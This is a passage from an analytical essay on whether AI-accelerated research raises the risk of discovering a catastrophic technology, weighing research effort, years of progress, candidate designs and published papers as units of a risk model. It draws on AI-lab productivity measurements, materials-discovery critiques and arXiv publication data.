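Delays are a similar problem, because some experiments have to follow one another and human drug trials take time however many researchers there are. To account for this, MacAskill and Moorhouse try a version in which progress grows with the logarithm of effort, so each tenfold increase in effort adds the same amount to the rate of progress. In this version, a ten-millionfold rise in effort makes progress only about 13 times as fast, even with no fishing out. They concede that the case for a century in a decade "no longer seems clear" once fishing out is added back. A tenfold speed-up would take about 160,000 times the effort under this formula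 and 21.5 times under the original equation, so the choice between two plausible curves changes the effort needed by a factor of several thousand.

Their first reply to these objections is that overall progress is an average across fields, so the slowest fields do not hold it back. They argue that mathematics, computer science, theoretical economics and computational biology could supply a century's worth of progress even if medicine and particle physics made none. They admit that a field can shrink as a share of the economy when it becomes more productive. The standard example is farming, which makes up less than one per cent of American GDP after huge gains in productivity. If AI made mathematics a thousand times as productive, the effect on the whole economy might be modest for the same reason.

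Second, they expect AI to make much better use of the experiments that people can run. It would be worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of human thought on designing an experiment and analysing the results. AI could also reanalyse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. Companies would have strong reasons to build more laboratories and eventually to staff them with robots. Third, AI researchers could master many fields at once, or work on one problem for the equivalent of thousands of lifetimes, which people cannot do.

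The second reply is persuasive for fields with good simulations or large stores of unused data. It is weaker where nobody knows enough to build a simulation, because the missing knowledge has to come from experiments.

### What AI companies measure

By late 2026 there was some direct evidence on how much AI adds to research effort, mostly from AI companies measuring their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) compared the running time of AI agents with the working time of staff. By mid-August, the research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work. Before June, total agent time had been less than total human time. If we count an hour of agent time as an hour of research, the AI multiplier for effort was about four.

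OpenAI published a second *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled *The jagged frontier*, in November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reported that the median researcher's daily use of agents in October was worth $2,400 at list prices, 62 per cent more than in September. Switching to more expensive models can account for part of such an increase, so spending may rise faster than the amount of work done.

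Researchers in the same study were also asked a hypothetical question about what they would give up to keep their agents, and the median answer was 40 per cent of their team's headcount. Taken literally, this means 60 people with agents are worth 100 without them, a multiplier of about 1.7. So even within one company, the AI multiplier for effort could be about four if we count hours of running time, or less than two if we ask researchers what the agents are worth.

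OpenAI also estimated how often agents finish research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. The share was 79 per cent for watching training runs for problems and 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models. EconoTimes notes OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so the rise may not be due only to better agents. Finished tasks are also not a count of discoveries, since an agent can monitor a training run perfectly without finding a new idea.

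OpenAI lists three measures of output: lines of code changed, experiments, and a capability score called OpenAI ECI. Experiments are the closest to draws from the urn, because each one might turn up something unexpected. But many experiments produce nothing new, and OpenAI noted in September that its researchers also had much more computing power than before, so AI cannot account for all of the increase in experiments. A capability score measures the result of the research, but it can rise by the same amount through one important discovery or a hundred small adjustments.

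Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) estimates how much of the company's research AI leads, and also measures human oversight and the use of computing power. It estimates that Anthropic's model Claude led 26 per cent of the work under human supervision in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

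We can't work out how much the total amount of research has grown from Claude's share of it. The total would have grown by about a third if people were leading as much research as before and Claude's work was additional, but not at all if Claude had only taken over work that people used to lead. In either case, we still wouldn't know how many discoveries the work produced.

None of these metrics measures how much faster research as a whole is going. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its measures of coding and experiments, because the tasks that are hardest to automate become the bottleneck. This had already happened at Anthropic, where Claude was producing so much code that human review had become the limiting step, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

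Estimates of the exchange rate vary widely, from about a 2.5-fold to a 40-fold increase in research effort or productivity to double progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from an AI safety research group, disputes Anthropic's claim about its model Mythos. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than the one it observed, or about 40-fold if the gain so far is fourfold. The post's author thinks that making each researcher about five times as fast would be enough. In the equation that MacAskill and Moorhouse use, 2.5 times the effort doubles progress, or 3.7 times if physical inputs stay fixed. The comparison is loose, since their equation covers all technology and counts extra researchers instead of faster ones. Better data may be slow to come. CSET's *When AI Builds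 AI*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, concludes that the existing evidence is insufficient for measuring or forecasting the automation of AI research.

### Whether either unit can serve as a draw

Human research effort is easy to count without knowing what is dangerous, since employers record hours and spending. AI effort is harder to count. Measuring it by running time gives an hour of a fast model the same weight as an hour of a slow one. MacAskill and Moorhouse use human equivalents, which depend on somebody's judgement of what the AI has contributed. That judgement can give extreme results for a specialised system, which may be worth millions of people at one task and none at another. For example, they credit the protein-structure program AlphaFold with millions of researcher-years.

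A more basic problem is that every draw in the urn model produces a ball, but most hours of research produce neither a technology nor a definite answer. A count of effort also includes work spent on repeat discoveries, which add no new danger.

According to the equation, progress ten times as fast takes 21.5 times the research effort for a tenth of the time, so a century of progress compressed into a decade uses about 2.2 times as many researcher-years as it would at the normal pace. If the hazard per researcher-year is constant, the compressed century would be about twice as dangerous, even if people made exactly the same discoveries. The extra danger would come entirely from wasted work, such as one team repeating another's. The 20-fold rise in effective researchers since 1930 is also a problem for the assumption of constant hazard, because yearly risk would have had to rise 20-fold too.

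Counting years of progress avoids the problem of duplication, because finding something a second time does not make the economy more productive. It also treats speed more sensibly. If the hazard per year of progress is steady, a century of progress carries the same total risk whether it takes a hundred years or ten, and AI only concentrates that risk into a shorter period. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that people would have less time to respond, but they say they "are not arguing" that faster progress would be worse than progress at the usual rate.

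But productivity is a poor measure of what people have discovered. MacAskill and Moorhouse's list of developments from the last century includes synthetic fertilisers and the transistor radio, but also the atomic bomb, Gödel's incompleteness theorems and second-wave feminism. Fertilisers raised output directly, while the bomb transformed the danger to civilization but did very little for productivity, so no one could tell from growth figures alone that it had been invented.

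A year of progress also includes thousands of discoveries, and two years with the same growth can include entirely different ones. The first reply about experiments relies on this, since it allows rapid progress in computational biology to make up for none in medicine. That may be reasonable for measuring average productivity, but not for someone worried about engineered viruses, because a decade that brought better ways to design a virus and no new vaccines could still count as a century of progress.

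## Counting candidate designs

Productivity growth combines many discoveries into one measure, while a count of candidates includes every design in a search, even those nobody makes. The largest AI multipliers so far are measured in candidate designs.

Suppose a team of chemists looks for a better catalyst by relying on experience. They consider a hundred molecules, make and test twenty, and one ends up in a factory. A second team has a program that proposes a million molecules and scores each one by calculation. The team makes and tests the twenty with the best scores, and again one ends up in a factory. The AI multiplier is 10,000 if we count the molecules each team considered, but 1 if we count those they made, tested in the laboratory or put to use.

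Proposing, testing, making and using a design are separate steps, and their order can vary. A calculation can test some of a design's properties before anyone makes it, but others show up only in a physical sample. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), which draws on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, says that AI agents make ideas and candidate solutions "abundant and relatively cheap". Testing them against reality remains slow and costly in most fields.

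### Proteins and crystals by the million

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, shows how large the numbers can get. According to *A new golden age of discovery* (2024), anyone can now look up 200 million predicted structures for free, whereas finding one by X-ray crystallography can take years and cost about $100,000. At that price, finding all 200 million by experiment would cost $20 trillion.

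In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that experiments would have needed 80 years and 300 billion hours of research to match what AlphaFold did in one year, which makes the AI multiplier about 80. They don't show the calculation, but 300 billion hours over 80 years is the full-time work of nearly two million people, or almost a fifth of the world's researchers by their count. With a smaller workforce, experiments would have taken longer and the multiplier would be higher.

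MacAskill and Moorhouse also warn that predictions do not fully replace experiments. AlphaFold mainly gives the final shape of a protein, without explaining why it folds that way, and experiments reveal other properties that matter for making drugs. Most of its predictions describe proteins that living things already make, so they add to what biologists know about existing molecules rather than providing new designs.

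GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that proposes inorganic crystals, is a better example of new designs. In November 2023 Amil Merchant and colleagues reported that it had found 2.2 million crystal structures, 384,870 of which they listed as stable. They called this "an order-of-magnitude expansion in stable materials known to humanity".

In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, the materials chemists Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) picked ten of the stable entries at random and found a matching structure for each in the standard database of known crystals. Ten is a small sample, but if half the entries had new structures, only about one in a thousand random samples of ten would all match known ones. The exact mixture of elements was often new, but many of the mixtures were trivial variations on known compounds.

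The main reason is that GNoME relied on calculations for absolute zero, at which atoms of two very similar elements can occupy separate positions in the crystal. At the temperatures where chemists make most such compounds, the atoms would mix at random. Cheetham and Seshadri note that the 14 rare-earth elements and yttrium have very similar chemistry. If a crystal had three positions that could each take any of these 15 elements, a program could list 3,375 arrangements where a chemist would see one familiar structure.

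The problem extends beyond the sample. Fixing similar atoms in separate positions makes a crystal less symmetrical, and the four most common symmetry types on the GNoME list, which cover about a third of it, all lack a centre of symmetry. Among known crystals, only one of the 24 most common types lacks one. About 11 per cent of the GNoME entries contain highly radioactive elements, some of which exist only in minute quantities.

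Cheetham and Seshadri concluded that GNoME had produced "a list of proposed compounds" rather than materials, because a compound becomes a material only when it does something useful. They had not found any strikingly novel compounds on the list but expected it to contain some, and they thought the underlying method was sound.

Researchers also disputed a claim, in a paper published the same month, that an AI-guided robotic laboratory had made over 40 new materials. According to Chemistry World's *Are we rushing ahead with AI in the lab?*, critics found "systematic errors all the way through", in both the computing and the experiments. 404 Media's *Google says it discovered millions of new materials with AI* reported that analyses of this work and GNoME by two outside groups suggested the research was oversold.

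The disagreement has continued. In *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, an essay about research at Google DeepMind, Kohli still describes GNoME as "charting new universes of stable materials". Smit and Garcia (2026) argue in *The data-only illusion in materials discovery* that AI can turn virtual predictions into real materials only when combined with deep chemical insight.

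GNoME illustrates the problem with treating every candidate as a draw. Its list of stable crystals added about nine new ones for every one that chemists already knew. If each new entry carried the same hazard as a known crystal, Laplace's rule would put the chance that the list contained a black ball at about 90 per cent. That is absurd, because hardly anyone had made these crystals. Either most of the entries were repeats, or a proposed crystal is far less dangerous than a real one, and probably both are true.

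### Research as sampling

Counting candidates does make sense in one economic model of research. Samuel Kortum (1997) treated each new idea as a random draw from a fixed distribution of productivity, with people using only the best idea found so far. Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, builds on this to work out how quickly the best idea improves as the number of candidates, *K*, increases.

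Suppose that the scores follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. The chance that a candidate scores above *x* is then e⁻ˣ, so out of *K* candidates we expect *K*e⁻ˣ to score above *x*. The best candidate will be somewhere near the level that only one is expected to pass, where *K*e⁻ˣ = 1. Solving for *x* gives

*x* = ln *K*

Ten times as many candidates raise the best score by only about 2.3 times the mean, because the natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.3. On average, the best of 10,000 candidates scores 9.8 times the mean, and the best of 100,000 scores 12.1 times the mean.

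The result depends on the tail of the distribution, meaning how quickly very high scores become rare. The table compares three of the distributions Jones considers. The last column gives the average improvement in the best score when a search grows from 10,000 candidates to 100,000.

| Distribution of scores | Best score grows in proportion to | Improvement from ten times the candidates |
|---|---|---|
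| Normal | the square root of ln *K* | 14% |
| Exponential | ln *K* | 24% |
| Pareto, with an exponent of 2 | the square root of *K* | 216% |

Kortum needed a Pareto distribution to explain steady economic growth, because its high scores are common enough for the best one to keep rising at a steady percentage rate. Jones shows that distributions with thinner tails also work if the number of candidates increases fast enough, as it can when ideas are combinations of ingredients. If a recipe can include or leave out each of *N* ingredients, there are 2ᴺ possible recipes. Twenty ingredients give about a million recipes, and thirty give about a billion.

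Jones suggests that researchers can evaluate that many combinations because they can dismiss most bad ones almost at once, and quotes the economist George Akerlof's remark that most combinations are "like chicken ice cream". Similarly, chess grandmasters often find the same move as a computer that searches billions of moves a second, while consciously considering only a tiny fraction of them.

An AI multiplier for candidates is hard to measure because a computer can record every design it rejects, while people reject most bad combinations without noticing and leave no record. If we compare the computer's full list with the few designs a person remembers considering, the multiplier will be enormous even when both arrive at the same answer.

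### Passing a threshold or breaking a record

The scores in these models measure productivity, but they can also measure how much harm a design could do. The effect of adding candidates then depends on what makes a design dangerous.

Suppose first that a design is dangerous if its score passes a fixed threshold. If the scores are exponential and the threshold is 20 times the mean, each candidate has about a 2-in-a-billion chance of passing it. A thousand candidates carry a total risk of about 2 in a million, and 10,000 carry ten times as much. The risk rises in proportion to the number of candidates even though the best score barely improves, because high scores become rare so quickly that raising the threshold by only 2.3 times the mean cuts the chance of passing it to a tenth.

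If people build their defences to withstand the worst threat they have seen, a design might instead be dangerous only if it is worse than everything before it. The chance that the *k*-th candidate breaks the record is 1/*k*, because each of the first *k* candidates is equally likely to be the worst. This holds for any distribution of scores, provided that the distribution stays the same and the draws are independent. Jones gives the example that, if the climate is not changing, the latest of *K* days has a 1/*K* chance of being the hottest.

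If there have already been 10,000 candidates, we can expect the next 1,000 to include 0.095 new records. If AI raises the number of new candidates to 10,000, we can expect 0.69, about seven times as many. The ratio falls over time, even if researchers keep producing 10,000 candidates a year with AI instead of 1,000 without it. In the tenth year, we can expect 0.095 records with AI and 0.051 without it, which is less than a twofold difference.

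The argument about AI depends on danger working like a threshold, since the hazard per draw is then the same for every candidate. Bostrom's definition of devastation sets a fixed amount of damage, but whether a design can cause that much also depends on how well people can defend themselves. If they prepare only for threats they have already seen, new records matter more. If they also develop general defences, the threshold rises and the hazard per candidate falls.

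Even if the threshold is fixed, nobody knows how high it is. Using Laplace's rule amounts to assuming that the threshold is a random draw from the same distribution as the candidates. After 10,000 safe candidates, the estimated risk is 9 per cent for the next 1,000 and 50 per cent for the next 10,000. These are almost exactly the chances of at least one new record, because after a safe history we know only that the threshold is higher than the highest score so far. Increasing the number of new candidates tenfold therefore multiplies the estimated risk by about five and a half, although the true risk might rise by more or less.

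### Searches that are not random

All these calculations assume that candidates are independent random draws, but AI systems search more selectively. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent that writes algorithms, generates a batch of candidates, keeps the highest-scoring ones and uses them to produce the next batch. Later candidates therefore tend to be better, so their chance of breaking the record can be much higher than 1/*k*. They may also be close copies of one another, in which case a thousand of them cover a much smaller range of designs than a thousand independent draws would. Jones acknowledges that recipes with many of the same ingredients might have similar scores, but leaves this for later work.

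AI can also help researchers choose which candidates to test. *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2024) models innovation as a search in which a program ranks the possible combinations and researchers then test them one by one. Suppose one design out of 1,000 works. Researchers who test the designs in random order will need about 500 tests on average to find it. If a program can reliably rank it in the top 50, they will need about 25. The ranking makes the search about twenty times as fast without changing the number of candidates.

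Good ranking also means that the chance of success per test is highest for the first few tests and falls as researchers work down the list. We therefore can't estimate this chance from tests that people chose in some other way.

Google DeepMind describes a small experiment in which Gary Peltz, a researcher at Stanford University, and the company's AI agent, Co-Scientist, each chose existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a form of scarring. Peltz picked two and Co-Scientist picked three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs showed any benefit, but two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring. Five drugs are too few to establish a success rate. But if AI does choose better candidates, people's past success rate is a poor guide to what AI will find.

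The hazard per candidate depends on the purpose of the search as well as on how many candidates it covers, so AI does not necessarily find dangerous designs more often. A program that ranks molecules by how well they treat a disease could move harmful ones down the list, especially if it also checks for side effects. Someone who wanted to cause harm could rank the same molecules differently.

### The backlog of untested ideas

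AI often proposes designs faster than anyone can test them. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed scientists about how AI was changing their work. About 41 per cent said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 per cent said that it had shrunk. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44 per cent of the 637 scientists also said their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years to a later stage of research, such as doing experiments or collecting data. The survey recruited scientists through online panels, so they may use AI more often than a random sample of scientists would.

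We can't tell from the survey how large the backlogs are, or how much of their growth is due to AI. But its results fit what we would expect when proposing candidates becomes much easier and testing them does not. Suppose a laboratory can test 100 candidates a year, and its scientists go from proposing 200 a year to proposing 20,000. The AI multiplier is 100 for proposals but still one for tests, and the backlog grows by 19,900 a year instead of 100.

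The extra proposals may still be useful, because the laboratory can choose the best 100 from a much larger pool. If the scores are exponential and the ranking is perfect, the best candidate from a pool 100 times as large will score higher by about 4.6 times the mean. If the ranking is poor, the gain could be close to zero. This is one reason Agrawal and colleagues warn that AI may bring little benefit without much more investment in testing.

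Checking also uses some of the time that AI saves. According to Hall, 89 per cent of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of that time checking its output, and 46 per cent spend more than a quarter. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) notes that AI agents have to be selective even before anything reaches a laboratory, because each simulation and each call to a model costs money.

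More laboratories would help, and several companies, including Google DeepMind, are building automated ones. DeepMind says these laboratories are expensive, suit only some fields and are still at an early stage. The biomedical data scientist James Zou told Hall that people can so far automate only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder.

### Whether an untested candidate is a draw

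We could count a draw when researchers propose a design, or only when someone tests it. Counting proposals leads to strange results. Thirty ingredients have just over a billion combinations, which an ordinary laptop could list in minutes. If each listed combination were a draw, making the list would empty that part of the urn, including any black balls. Yet nobody would be in more danger than before, because nobody could tell which combinations were dangerous.

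A draw therefore seems to require some knowledge of what the design does, and even making the design may not be enough. Cheetham and Seshadri had earlier studied major breakthroughs in materials, such as high-temperature superconductors and lithium-ion batteries, and found that most came from exploring compounds that chemists already knew. A dangerous compound could likewise be listed in a catalogue for decades before anyone discovered what it could do.

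A technology can cause a disaster even if nobody understands the danger beforehand. In Bostrom's strange-matter example, running the physics experiment would cause the disaster, but a proposal for the experiment would be harmless if nobody carried it out.

Predictions of varying quality fall between a bare proposal and a laboratory test. GNoME's calculations predicted whether a crystal would be stable, but gave almost no information about its possible uses. More accurate and relevant predictions would help people identify which designs were worth making, and so bring them closer to a draw. If a prediction were good enough for someone to rely on without a test, publishing it could be as dangerous as publishing an experimental result.

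In mathematics and much of computer science, testing a candidate is already almost as easy as proposing one. A program can write a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and programmers can often test code automatically. The AI multiplier for tested candidates can therefore be nearly as large as the one for proposals. In biology it is likely to be much smaller, because a computer can propose a protein in seconds but someone still has to make it and see what it does in a living system.

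If we count only tested candidates, the backlog of untested designs consists of postponed draws. A laboratory that later automated its experiments could work through years of proposals in a short time, so the number of draws could jump long after AI produced the designs. Judging the danger by the backlog's size would probably overstate it, because researchers usually test the most promising candidates first. But they rank candidates by expected usefulness, and a design that looks useless for its intended purpose could still be dangerous.

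## Counting papers

Researchers never publish most of the designs they test, but academics usually publish the results they think worth reporting. Papers are the easiest research output to count because databases already list them. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAlex, a free database of research, held 265.7 million papers in March 2025. Only about 66 million of these were English papers from journals and conferences since 1980, so the total depends heavily on what we accept as a paper.

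The number of papers published each year has also grown quickly. *Quantifying the Cognitive Extent of Science* (Milojević, 2015) cites estimates of between 5 and 9 per cent a year. When a yearly count has grown at a steady rate for a long time, each new year adds about that same percentage to the total from all earlier years. Under Laplace's rule, growth of 5 to 9 per cent therefore gives an estimated risk of about 5 to 8 per cent for the next year, far more than the 0.4 per cent we get from counting calendar years since 1750. If AI doubled the number of papers published next year, the estimate would rise to between 9 and 15 per cent.

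### What AI has done to the count

The most recent evidence comes from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Some of the doubling since 2024 would have happened without AI, because submissions were already growing at a long-run rate of about 9 per cent a year. That growth alone would have brought them to about 24,400 by September 2026, which would make the AI multiplier 40,363 / 24,400, or about 1.65.

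Even that overstates how much AI helps people write papers, because many of the extra papers are about AI. Contaldi (2026) separated the two effects by excluding every paper listed under computer science. The number of remaining papers grew by 8 per cent a year from January 2022 to November 2025, much as it had before ChatGPT. It then jumped shortly after companies released models that could work for long periods with little supervision. From December 2025 to September 2026 it was 17 per cent above the earlier trend, which gives an AI multiplier of about 1.17 if AI caused the whole excess. Contaldi did not try to detect AI-written text, so the case that AI caused the jump rests on its timing and on which fields grew most.

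Mathematics grew the most, from 3,945 papers in September 2025 to 8,203 in September 2026. Allowing for its usual growth of about 7 per cent, the multiplier for September 2026 was about 1.9. Two-thirds of the increase came from more people publishing, and single-author papers rose from 1,142 to 3,049. In *The gold-rush effect*, Bellina, Di Bona and colleagues (2026) found that earlier growth also came from a rising number of authors, while papers per active author stayed roughly constant for decades.

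Fields that depend on experiments changed less. Growth in theoretical particle physics rose from 4 per cent in 2025 to 22 per cent in 2026, while in experimental particle physics it fell from 14 to 11 per cent. We would expect this if AI speeds up reasoning and writing but not laboratory work. For Contaldi's own paper, an AI agent collected the data, ran the statistics and wrote a first draft in under four hours. Contaldi thinks this would otherwise have taken at least a week.

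On 1 October 2026 arXiv began limiting each submitter to two papers a month. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap and explains that moderators used to rely on practical limits on how fast people could produce papers. *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that submissions still reached a record 42,152 in October. Contaldi's data may explain why the cap had so little effect. Only 23.5 per cent of September's mathematics papers had an author with three or more papers that month, so the cap could not have blocked more than that share.

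Avasthi (2026) objects that how much science enters the record now depends on volunteer moderators' time rather than on how much science people do. This would also be a problem for anyone using papers as draws. A stricter cap could lower the count without preventing any discoveries, or it could encourage people to put several results into one paper, which would change how much one draw represents.

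Even the measured growth of one category depends on the counting rule. Avasthi reports that submissions to arXiv's AI category rose more than sixfold in two years, but by Contaldi's figures they only doubled. One possible reason is that Contaldi includes papers filed mainly under another category and also listed under AI.

### Output per researcher

Another way to estimate the AI multiplier is to compare researchers who use AI with those who do not. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024. They trained a detector of AI-written text on abstracts from before 2023 and language-model rewrites of them. They treated an author's first flagged paper as the start of AI use, and compared the author's output before and after with that of similar authors who had no flagged papers.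 Output rose by 36 per cent on arXiv, 53 per cent on the biology site bioRxiv and 60 per cent on SSRN, which covers social science, law and the humanities.

*Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet, 2026) showed that this method can produce an apparent rise in output even if AI has no effect. Suppose an author writes one paper a month on average, and a detector flags 30 per cent of all papers at random. The month before the author's first flagged paper by definition contains only unflagged papers, which average 0.7 a month. When the author returns to the usual one paper a month, output seems to have risen by 43 per cent.

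To test this on real data, Renault and colleagues replaced the AI detector with a search for the ordinary words "data", "paper" and "find". Output appeared to rise by about 45 per cent after the first paper containing one of these words, compared with 43 per cent in their reconstruction of the original study.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) reply in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* that the problem is real but explains only part of the rise. They identified AI users from papers written in 2023 and found that those users' output was 17 to 25 per cent higher in the first half of 2024 than in the first half of 2022. The same test on data from before ChatGPT showed no rise. The comparison of 2024 with 2022 has no control group, so the increase may include growth that would have happened anyway. A more cautious comparison, with a control group that included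 people who adopted AI later, gave an increase of about 7 per cent. They regard this as a lower bound on the association and do not claim that AI caused the increase.

The lower figures fit Contaldi's data more easily. If some authors wrote 7 per cent more papers, the change would hardly show in the total, but a rise of a third or more among a large share of authors should have been visible well before late 2025.

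Hao and colleagues studied a broader kind of AI use over a much longer period. They trained a program to recognise papers that use AI methods, including older ones such as image-recognition networks, and applied it to 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not. But productive scientists may simply be more likely to try new methods. When Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, those who took up AI in their third year were publishing only 9.6 per cent more by their tenth. Comparing similar scientists therefore reduces the AI multiplier per scientist from 3.02 to 1.10.

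### Papers and topics

More papers don't always mean more ideas, since people can write many papers about the same idea. Hao and colleagues used a language model to place each paper in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects are close together. They repeatedly drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers from each field, and measured the distance from the centre of each sample to its farthest paper. This distance was 4.63 per cent smaller for the AI papers, so the same number of AI papers covered a range of subjects about 0.95 times as wide.

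To turn this into an AI multiplier for topics, we need to know how many new topics the extra papers cover. If topics increase in proportion to papers, we can multiply the two figures. If the extra papers only cover existing topics, the multiplier stays at 0.95.

| Comparison | AI multiplier for papers | For topics, if they increase in proportion to papers | For topics, if extra papers add none |
|---|---|---|---|
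| All scientists | 3.02 | 2.9 | 0.95 |
| Scientists with similar early careers | 1.10 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

These figures are rough, because they measure a distance rather than count topics, and a single unusual paper can determine that distance. Hao and colleagues describe the result as a 4.63 per cent fall in the "volume" of topics, but their space has 768 dimensions. If the distance were the radius of a sphere in that space, shrinking it by 4.63 per cent would cut the volume by a factor of several thousand trillion, which is not a plausible estimate of how much AI reduced the number of topics.

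Milojević measured breadth more directly, by splitting the titles of 20 million articles in physics, astronomy and biomedicine into phrases such as "mass-energy equivalence". The measure is the number of different phrases in a sample of 10,000 phrases, which takes about 3,000 articles. Over periods of 67 to 125 years, the number of articles published each year grew a hundredfold to a thousandfold, while the number of different phrases per sample grew only a few-fold. American physics broadened fastest in the 1970s, when the number of papers was barely growing. *Freshness and Informativity Weighted Cognitive Extent* (2024) found a similar gap in computational linguistics.

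Milojević's method uses samples of equal size, so it does not give the total number of concepts in a year's papers. A thousand samples could contain many more concepts than one. Bellina and colleagues came closer to a total by counting each combination of keywords the first time it appeared in OpenAlex. They found that the number of new combinations grew almost as fast as the number of papers. But a thousand keywords can form nearly half a million pairs, so researchers can keep producing new combinations long after they stop adding new keywords. Whether topics keep pace with papers depends largely on whether we count concepts or combinations of them.

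AI may also lead researchers to read more widely while studying a narrower range of topics. Kusumegi and colleagues found that after researchers began using language models, they were 12 per cent more likely to cite books and cited slightly newer work. This is compatible with the results of Hao and colleagues, who mostly studied older AI methods and found that scientists used them where data were plentiful. Language models could therefore affect the range of topics differently.

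### Disruptive papers

Perhaps only papers that change the direction of a field should count as draws. One measure of this, the CD index, is based on whether later papers cite a paper alone or along with the work it built on. Suppose ten later papers cite a paper or its references. Six cite only the paper, two cite both, and two cite only the references. The score is the six minus the two that cite both, divided by ten, or 0.4. A score of 1 means that all the later papers cite only the paper, as if it had replaced its references.

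Park and colleagues (2023) applied this index to almost 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents, and reported that both had become less disruptive over time. If so, the number of disruptive papers might have stayed fairly steady while the total rose sharply. But *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst, Algaba and colleagues, 2024) traced most of the decline to faulty records. When a database lists no references for a paper, a single citation gives it the maximum score of 1. A bug in the plotting software had hidden nearly a million papers with that score from the charts, although they still counted towards the averages.

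Holst and colleagues checked a random sample of papers with the maximum score of 1 and no listed references, and found that 93 per cent did have references in the original document. Such errors became rarer over time, which lowered the average score. Without the papers and patents that scored 1, the decline almost disappeared for papers and became much smaller for patents. This is strong evidence against the original finding for papers, and disruptive papers may have multiplied along with the rest.

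Hao and colleagues found that AI papers had lower disruption scores than other papers, even though researchers cited them more. The usual version of the disruption index requires five years of citations, so we can't yet tell whether this is true of the papers behind the recent surge. A high score would also be weak evidence of danger, since a new statistical method can transform a field without threatening anyone.

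### Where papers and draws come apart

Suppose a team works out a cheap way to make a deadly virus and splits the work into five papers, each describing one step. Counting papers gives five draws, none of them the black ball, because a reader needs all five papers to make the virus. If the team had published everything in one paper, that would have counted as one draw, a black ball. AI may be making such splits more common. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) analysed 1.1 million papers and found more signs of AI-modified text in shorter papers, in crowded research areas and among authors who posted often. This could also be because those authors adopt AI sooner.

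A replication adds a paper but no new discovery, so it should not count as a new ball. It can still matter, because people may hesitate to use a surprising result until another laboratory confirms it. A wrong result may not correspond to any ball. For example, a mistaken recipe for an easily made bomb would not work, but it would still appear in a database alongside the correct ones. If AI produced many wrong papers, the count would rise and the hazard per paper would fall.

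Weak papers are also getting harder to filter out by how well they are written. Kusumegi and colleagues found that papers with more complex writing were more likely to get through peer review if they showed no signs of AI use, but less likely if they were AI-assisted.

A review article poses the opposite problem. It may contain no discoveries, but if it gathers scattered results and explains them clearly, it can enable many people to do something that only a few specialists could do before. The blogger Bostrom describes does the same in a blog post, which a count of papers would omit.

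The atomic bomb is the hardest case for counting each paper as one draw, because its builders worked in secret and no paper announced it. Milojević found that the number of papers in American physics journals fell fivefold during the Second World War, apparently because so many physicists were doing work they did not publish. If the risk per paper had been steady, American physics would have been unusually unlikely to produce a dangerous technology in those years, which is when the bomb was built. Counting topics instead would not have helped, because the published papers covered as wide a range as before.

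### Hazard per paper

Nobody has measured the hazard per paper, but the absence of a black ball so far sets a limit on it. Suppose that each of the 265.7 million papers in OpenAlex was an independent draw with the same hazard. If that hazard were above about 1 in 90 million, there would have been at least a 95 per cent chance of a black ball among them. This limit still allows considerable risk, because at 1 in 90 million the next ten million papers would have about an 11 per cent chance of including a black ball.

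The assumption that every paper has the same hazard is also implausible, since a paper on number theory is unlikely to be as dangerous as one on making viruses spread more easily. Suppose researchers publish 1,000 mathematics papers a year with no hazard and 1,000 biology papers with a hazard of one in a million each. AI then doubles the mathematics papers and leaves biology unchanged. The AI multiplier for papers is 1.5, but the yearly risk stays at 0.1 per cent because the average hazard per paper falls by a third.

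Something like this seems to be happening on arXiv. Mathematics accounted for 62 per cent of the increase in papers outside computer science between September 2025 and September 2026. Quantitative biology had 3.4 per cent fewer papers in the first nine months of 2026 than in the same period of 2025. But that category is small, with 249 papers in September, and the growth that Kusumegi and colleagues found on bioRxiv suggests that AI may be increasing output elsewhere in biology.

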